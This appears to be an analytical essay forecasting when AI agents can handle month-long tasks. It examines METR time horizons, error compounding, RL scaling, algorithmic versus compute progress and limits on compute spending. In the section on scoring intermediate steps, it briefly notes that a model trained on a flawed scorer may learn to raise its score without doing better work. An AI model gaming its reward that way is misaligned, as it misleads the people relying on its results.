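The record of new algorithms shows a similar pattern. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected the history of improvements on seven problems, including training a small language model, playing chess and compressing text. Progress had not clearly accelerated on any of the seven by August, even though AI had contributed to two of them. By contrast, the discovery of security flaws and mathematical results had sped up noticeably. Erdil would expect this difference if many algorithmic ideas need expensive experiments, but the seven problems are also old, and the easy gains may have run out.

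### Does a lag stop the trend?

Defenders of short timelines reply that success rates at work understate progress because people delegate harder tasks as models improve. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's figures partly avoid this problem because they compare tasks of similar length, but researchers could still be handing over messier four-hour tasks than before. Researchers could also have learned which tasks agents do well, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. OpenAI warns that its figures don't separate the effect of better models from changes in what people delegate.

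A better reply is that a constant gap only delays a trend. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months, and a 133-fold gap is a delay of about 28. The internal figures resemble old benchmark results. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that METR had given o3, released in April 2025, an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, and GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Naam's figure of 12 minutes for autumn 2026 is therefore about a year and a half behind the benchmark.

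Naam answers that the lag isn't constant, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Whether that is right depends on the reliability level. The results below come from fitting METR's curve separately to OpenAI's success rates for March and October, then extending the trend between them to a task of one working month.

| Reliability | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | One month reached |
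| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

At 50% reliability, the trend on real tasks is nearly as steep as METR's, and AI reaches month-long real tasks about two years after it reaches month-long benchmark tasks. At 80% reliability, the date is close to Erdil's. The results differ because success on long tasks rose proportionally more than success on shorter ones, which makes the fitted curve shallower and keeps its upper end almost where it was.

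The 80% row deserves little confidence, however. Each curve is fitted to only two numbers and extrapolated to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks they describe. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes and the forecast date the end of 2029. A worse result on long tasks would have brought the forecast forward by more than a decade, which is absurd. Monthly success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence than any fitted curve.

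The other reply is that AI companies may not need to automate everything else before they automate AI research. Most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak inside such a company, which needs no regulator's permission to change how its own researchers work. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By October, they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Johnston and colleagues found that adoption outside OpenAI was lower and more uneven, so the delay could be long in law or medicine but short in AI research.

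But OpenAI's figures already come from AI research, which this reply treats as the exception. OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time on half-day tasks, and in September high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what they wrote. The survey of OpenAI's staff also somewhat supports Erdil's point about experiments, since the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's people but only 30% of its compute to keep their agents.

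## Does the compute needed rise steeply with the length of the task?

On OpenAI's internal tasks, as on METR's benchmark, agents fail more often the longer the task would take a person. The compute needed to fix this depends on why it happens. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from.

### Compounding error

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. The length it completes half the time is then:

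n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

In a 2023 debate, LeCun applied this formula to tokens to argue that language models accumulate errors, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Even at 99.999% accuracy per token, a model would get through a million tokens without an error only about once in 22,000 attempts.

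Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions but reach a more hopeful conclusion. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% barely shows on a test with one step, but it takes the model from 69 steps to 138. Someone who looked only at short tests would see progress slowing while that length kept doubling.

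Both arguments depend on the false assumption that models never correct themselves. Some of the October 2026 proof attempts used an estimated 20 million tokens. A model that never corrected itself could get through even 10 million tokens half the time only if it averaged no more than one mistake per 14 million tokens. Models make far more mistakes than that, but they notice and undo many of them. Kwa and colleagues had already seen this in transcripts of failed runs, where newer models were much more likely than older ones to adapt to their mistakes instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. So p in the formula should count only the mistakes a model never corrects.

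### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models carry out a long plan when they don't have to do the planning. They gave each model a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest of the models compared got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

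Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't account for. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Models did worse at turn 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Very large models did well after a long history of correct answers, but still did worse after a history of wrong ones. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of errors by adding another. Wrong answers in the history didn't have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

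The researchers then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 made about one unrepaired error in 9,800 steps, and Gemini about one in 540. The models date from 2025, and the task is very artificial. Numbers can be added in any order, whereas a programmer has to make a repair before testing it.

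None of this shows how much compute it takes to halve the error rate, but the historical record gives a rough idea. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while METR's 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold a year over the whole period and about 7-fold a year after 2023. If those rates reflect a stable relationship, going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month takes 2.1 OOMs of effective compute at the slower pace and 1.4 at the faster one. That is somewhat steeper than proportional growth, which would take 1.1 OOMs. This estimate assumes that all the progress came from effective compute, and nobody knows whether the relationship will hold for tasks longer than those METR has measured.

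### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea of compounding error to METR's results, replacing steps with minutes of human time. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. This is a constant hazard rate, like that of a radioactive atom, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

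The model makes a prediction that anyone can check. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, came fairly close. Later models did not. (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the pair for that model on METR's original tasks.)

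| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

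The newer models fail too often on short tasks, or succeed too often on long ones, for a single failure rate to explain both. Part of the mismatch may come from a few odd failures. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the ratio fell to about 4.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which the hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people was 0.37. On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail in each minute as it gets further into a task, and the effect is stronger for people.

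The choice of curve matters a great deal for task lengths far from the 50% horizon. All three curves below give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the last two also match its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a one-month task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard rate | 10 minutes | 1 in 15,000 |
| Weibull, k = 0.49 | 7 seconds | 8% |
| METR's logistic curve | 20 seconds | 17% |

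METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, explaining that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", which is a serious gap because much useful work needs 99% reliability.

### Why a flat curve can mislead

The flat curve could mean that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, which would make long tasks more likely to succeed than if the rate were constant. The same curve could also appear if every task had its own constant rate and some tasks were much harder per minute than others.

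Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours, a ratio of nearly 7. The hazard rate seems to fall only because the tasks the agent hasn't failed after the first few hours are mostly the easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the ratio is 4 or more, METR's curve is compatible with a constant hazard rate on every task, and also with a rising one.

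Some evidence supports the mixed-task explanation. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon showed that tasks differ in more than length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of tasks of the same kind across 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a roughly constant factor with each added step, as a constant hazard rate predicts. In the other eight, the model did almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly.

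Zhao also used METR's repeated runs of each task, which help to separate hard tasks from late failures. This analysis showed no sign of a falling hazard rate, and it showed signs of a rising one for several of the best models. The signs of a rising rate disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. They also depend on the opening steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short task.

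Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each result feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain continued to 96. A longer task can therefore lower a model's accuracy on the early steps, in addition to giving it more steps to get wrong.

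The same experiments suggest that restarting a long task partway through from a correct value can reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to that of a short chain.

If an agent's hazard rate is constant, the compute it needs rises exponentially with the length of the task when no one checks the work along the way, but only in proportion to length when someone does. For example, an agent with a half-life of 12 hours would need about 15,000 attempts on average to do a month's work in one go. If someone could check the work every 12 hours and send back only the failed part, the agent would need about 28 attempts at 12-hour pieces, or twice the work of a single perfect run. Lean provides such checks for proofs, but a person would have to do much of the checking in the redesign of an unfamiliar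 firm's trading tool.

### Training longer or thinking longer

A developer can try to lower the error rate by giving the model more RL or by letting it think for longer on each task. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a chart for each option, plotting accuracy on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord worked out in 2025 that each axis covered a factor of about 100, and that the line for RL was half as steep as the line for thinking time.

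A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. By this measure, matching the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute takes a hundredfold increase in RL compute.

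More RL can still take less total compute than longer thinking, because a company does the RL once but runs inference on every task. The invented model with 400 billion parameters used 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP on RL and uses 8 × 10^17 on a million-token task. Multiplying its RL compute by 100 adds 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while letting it think ten times as long adds 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP to each task. The extra RL therefore takes less compute once customers have run about 44 million tasks, which a popular model would reach quickly. For a single hard proof, longer thinking takes far less.

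Ord was more worried about what would happen once RL made up a large share of training compute. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for R1-Zero as on pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total by about a third. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that companies would soon be unable to scale up RL without greatly increasing total compute, and *METR Time Horizons* gave the same reason for expecting a slowdown. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, so the companies may have had more room to scale up RL than Ord thought, or may have found better ways to use the same compute.

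### Where RL levels off

AIME problems have short answers, and nobody outside the companies has comparable charts for week-long tasks. The most careful public study of RL scaling is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

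R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. With B at 2, close to the value they fitted for their best recipe, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much compute. After that, even a hundredfold increase adds little. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run lasting 100,000 chip-hours, and it predicted the second half well.

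This rise is much steeper than the one in OpenAI's charts, but the two aren't directly comparable. Khatri and colleagues trained a fixed model repeatedly on the same set of mathematics problems, so it had a limited amount to learn. Their finding that the performance ceiling can change matters more for long tasks. With one recipe, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

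They also compared a limit of about 14,000 tokens per attempt with one of 32,000. With the higher limit, performance improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, so longer reasoning took more compute to show a benefit, at least over this small range. They left RL on multi-step agentic work for later studies.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually comes so late that most training runs never reach it. Before then, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. Extrapolating to twice the compute worked well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning, where training was noisier. Those skills matter most for agents, so forecasts of how much more RL they need are less reliable.

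### What long runs cost

Prices also indicate how compute rises with task length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of how the time horizon grows with the budget per task, and divided each budget by the horizon it reached to get a cost per hour of human work. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its most efficient, but $13 near its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

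GPT-5's total budget per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240 while the length rose from 45 minutes to two hours. Cost grew as roughly the 3.3rd power of length. If that continued, a month-long task would cost about $500 million, and the true figure would be higher because the curve of length against budget was still flattening. Spending more on GPT-5 won't make month-long tasks achievable, so progress depends on whether each new model can complete longer tasks for the same budget.

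Ord thought there was moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising from one model to the next, which would mean that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending. He warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's, which were high, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

A critic on LessWrong found a larger problem. Ord divided the maximum budget for any task by the 50% horizon, but models spend some of that money succeeding at much longer tasks, which raises the horizon. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. Across successive frontier models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled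 about every three months.

The critic's numbers are better for judging METR's trend because they measure actual runs instead of budgets. They probably understate the cost of work in general, since a model succeeds most often on tasks that are cheap for it. Including failed runs raised the median for o1 and o3 but hardly changed it for most other models.

Both analyses are compatible with compute rising steeply with task length for any one model. In July 2026, METR (2026) drew agents' returns to spending as flattening sooner than people's, and judged this accurate for most tasks at the time. METR also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the point where an agent becomes more expensive than a person for the same result. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. Fewer steps should push the expenditure horizon further out.

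### Why RL on long tasks could be expensive

Pretraining gives feedback on every token, but the simplest form of RL gives only a single pass or fail for a whole attempt. If the invented model spends ten million tokens on an attempt, generating and learning from that attempt takes 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The same compute in pretraining would provide feedback on 13 million tokens.

Low success rates make this worse. Khatri and colleagues point out that when every attempt at a problem gets the same score, a model trained with the usual method learns nothing from that problem. A model that almost always fails therefore uses a lot of compute without learning. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the table shows how much compute each success would take on tasks of different lengths, relative to a 12-hour task, assuming that compute per attempt rises in proportion to task length.

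| Length of training task | Constant hazard rate | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 2.5 |
| 48 hours | 32 | 7 |
| 96 hours | 1,024 | 18 |
| 167 hours | 108,000 | 41 |

The figures in the bottom row differ by more than three orders of magnitude, depending only on which curve is right. The smaller figure may also be too low. If METR's curve is flat because some long tasks are easy, most of the 41-fold compute produces successes on those easy tasks, and the model still gets almost no useful feedback on the hard ones.

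The most obvious way around this is to lengthen the tasks gradually. If the developer starts with tasks the model completes half the time and moves to longer ones as it improves, each success takes about two attempts. Compute per success then rises only in proportion to task length, or about 14-fold from 12-hour tasks to month-long ones. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling with a related method, dropping problems once the model solved them 90% of the time.

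Developers can also score intermediate steps, for instance by running a program's tests after each change. The model then gets many scores per attempt and can learn which step went wrong. But it is hard to find scores that reflect whether the project is on track. A poor design can pass every test for weeks, and a model that learns from a flawed scorer may learn to raise its score without doing better work. Starting some attempts from a verified midpoint avoids repeating the early work, but it gives no practice in choosing the early steps.

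Transfer from shorter tasks would make the largest difference, since developers would then need few month-long attempts. The growth of METR's horizons suggests that a good deal does transfer. So does the running-sum experiment, in which reasoning models kept accurate totals over hundreds of steps, though they had presumably never practised that exact task. Neither result tests skills that come up only in long projects, such as knowing when to abandon a plan after two weeks. If those skills need long training samples, Cotra's long effective horizon would still apply to that part of the work.

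### A method that works before it is affordable

A sceptic of present methods described another possibility in a LessWrong discussion. Researchers might find a way to make reasoning reliable at any length, but the compute or memory it needs might grow very fast as the reasoning gets longer. Evidence that the method works could then arrive well before anyone has enough compute or memory to use it for weeks at a time.

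One plausible reason for such growth is the compute a transformer uses to relate each token to the earlier text. If a task takes twice as many tokens and the model keeps them all in its context, this part of the compute quadruples. A model that worked from short notes instead would avoid most of this compute, provided the notes left out nothing important.

Suppose the new method completes a 12-hour task for $100. The table compares three ways its cost might grow as tasks get longer, including the 3.3rd power from GPT-5's budget curve.

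| How cost grows with length | One working month | One working year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion | $1,400 | $17,000 |
| As the square | $19,000 | $2.8 million |
| As the 3.3rd power | $590,000 | $2.2 billion |
| A person at $120 an hour | $20,000 | $240,000 |

If the cost of a given piece of work fell threefold every year, the steepest version would match human cost on month-long tasks after about three years, and on year-long tasks after more than eight. An AI company might not wait that long, because it could reasonably pay $590,000 for a month of research that improved its next model. A law firm would have no reason to pay that for a month of ordinary work. If the method appeared in 2027, it could change AI research that year but might not change most offices until 2030 or later.

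## How much progress comes from compute, and how long can compute keep growing?

Work that is too expensive for AI today can become affordable in two ways. Companies buy more and better chips, which perform more operations, and researchers find algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If all the progress came from hardware, an ability that needed a million times more effective compute would need hardware that performs a million times more operations, which nobody could pay for soon. If most of the progress comes from algorithms, far less hardware would be enough.

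The table shows how long six orders of magnitude would take. Training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency grew threefold and effective compute, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold. A company with a constant budget would get roughly 1.4-fold growth a year, because chips keep getting cheaper. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains from compute and algorithms multiply.

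| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share if compute grows 3.6-fold | Six OOMs, compute growing 3.6-fold | Six OOMs, compute growing 1.4-fold | Six OOMs, compute fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 42% | 6.3 years | 11 years | 15.1 years |
| 3-fold | 46% | 5.8 years | 9.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 58% | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 10-fold | 64% | 3.9 years | 5.2 years | 6 years |

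If algorithms improve sixfold a year, keeping machines at their present size delays the result by about three years. At 2.5-fold a year, the delay is almost nine years. The last column assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if machines stopped growing, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to find improvements.

### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a post that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that figure in any single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post.

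Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. METR's 50% horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of at least 180. If Opus 4.6 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, it used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, and the size of the training run explains very little of the increase.

Anthropic hasn't said which models those are. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about what outsiders estimate for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which xAI and OpenAI trained in 2024, so even if Fable 5 used that much, the largest training runs hardly grew in two years.

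This helps to explain a guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms supply perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, an 80% share would require algorithms to improve about 170-fold a year, which nobody believes. If the compute in each run grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would need to improve about fivefold a year.

"Algorithms" here means everything except the number of operations, including better data and better tasks for RL. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up even if training runs don't get much larger, as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research.

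### The pretraining loss curves

Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, but two have now published how well their models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's pretraining losses on 22 November, and a post by Kaplan later reported Anthropic's. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. The two companies' scales differ, so the losses below are comparable only within a company. The last column is Anthropic's internal capabilities index, the AECI.

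| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Companies measure loss before RL begins, so it doesn't reflect what RL adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index, and GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. A forecaster following only the loss curve would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all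 of its progress in that time came from later stages of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index.

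One explanation for the bend is that AI has begun to speed up the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute for larger runs. Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data.

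Anthropic's curve gives some support to gw. Its loss fell by 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, from 0.313 to 0.250, and then by 0.043 a year to 0.225 for the November model. The recent rate is about twice the earlier one, and it looks faster than it otherwise would because it includes a model that Anthropic hasn't released. If AI's help with research were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic's acceleration should have been closer to sevenfold too.

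Neither curve separates the effects of compute and algorithms, since a larger run and a better algorithm both lower the loss. Converting a fall in loss into effective compute also requires knowing the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove. If the loss above the floor shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in effective compute, as in the Chinchilla scaling law, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra corresponds to a threefold increase with a floor of zero and a 16-fold increase with a floor of 0.5.

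### Gains that appear only at large scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates from benchmark scores that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three. Other research found a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only a factor of 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped.

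The missing gains seem to come from innovations that help large runs much more than small ones. Before transformers, the leading design for language was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2017 gives about 77 times.

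Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, which replaced a 2020 rule from Kaplan and others, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the estimate for 2023 is for training runs many orders of magnitude larger.

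If they are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was one or two ideas producing larger gains as companies built larger machines. Even if nobody discovered anything new, progress measured against an LSTM would keep rising with the size of the run, while progress measured against a transformer would be zero. The "compute fixed" column in the first table is then too optimistic, because part of the measured gain would disappear if runs stopped growing.

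How much would disappear depends on how often companies measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The first year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the new algorithms to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. The first year's algorithms might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, which would be a 2.5-fold gain.

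Davidson concludes that the bias is small when companies compare models a year or less apart. But it adds up over a long forecast. With fixed hardware, gaining six OOMs would take 11.5 years at 3.3-fold growth a year and 15 years at 2.5-fold. Companies could settle the question by publishing the real numbers, as Davidson asks.

A second set of small experiments suggests that better data contributed more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below the estimates for frontier models. Their models were too small to benefit much from ideas whose benefits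 grow with scale. They also argue that new designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small-scale efficiency measurements don't capture this. Careful data filtering probably helps large models less, since they have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

### Finding better algorithms takes compute

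The LSTM comparison supports Erdil's point that researchers can miss some improvements when they test ideas only in small training runs. A team that compared the two designs this way would have seen an eightfold advantage and missed most of the additional advantage in larger runs.

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A training run just under 10^26 FLOP, such as the hypothetical one with 50,000 chips, takes about 67 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $135 million, or 1.5% of that bill. Even ten such runs would leave most of the research budget for experiments, synthetic data and practice tasks.

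So a company can keep its training runs small and still need enormous amounts of hardware. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he says in the same post that it has mattered less than algorithms. Both can be true if compute now contributes mostly by helping researchers find better algorithms. In that case, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute.

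### How long spending can keep growing

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Each dollar also buys about 1.4 times as much computing every year, so the computing available is growing roughly 5.6-fold a year for Anthropic and 4.2-fold for OpenAI.

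Anthropic's spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. From $40 billion a year in late 2026, it would reach $160 billion in 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029. Before the end of 2028, Anthropic would be spending more per year than the $800 billion total of all the chip contracts in its filing. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, judging by Anthropic's building plans. That may well be right for 2027, but financing may well have become an obstacle by 2029.

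Physical construction also takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an analysis from 2025, estimates that a company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion may need its own power plant, which takes two to three. At $300 billion, the world would need new chip factories, which take four to five. (Only three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and their factories take years to build too.)

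On this estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Spending figures up to autumn 2026 show no slowdown yet. But at fourfold growth Anthropic would pass $300 billion a year early in 2028, and a factory to supply chips at that scale would already have to be well under construction.

Nesov's 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* makes the fullest case for a slowdown. A frontier training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $35 billion in 2026. If the cost kept rising sixfold every two years, it would reach about $150 billion in 2028, which a company might just manage, and $900 billion in 2030. Nesov argues that funding can't sustain this pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

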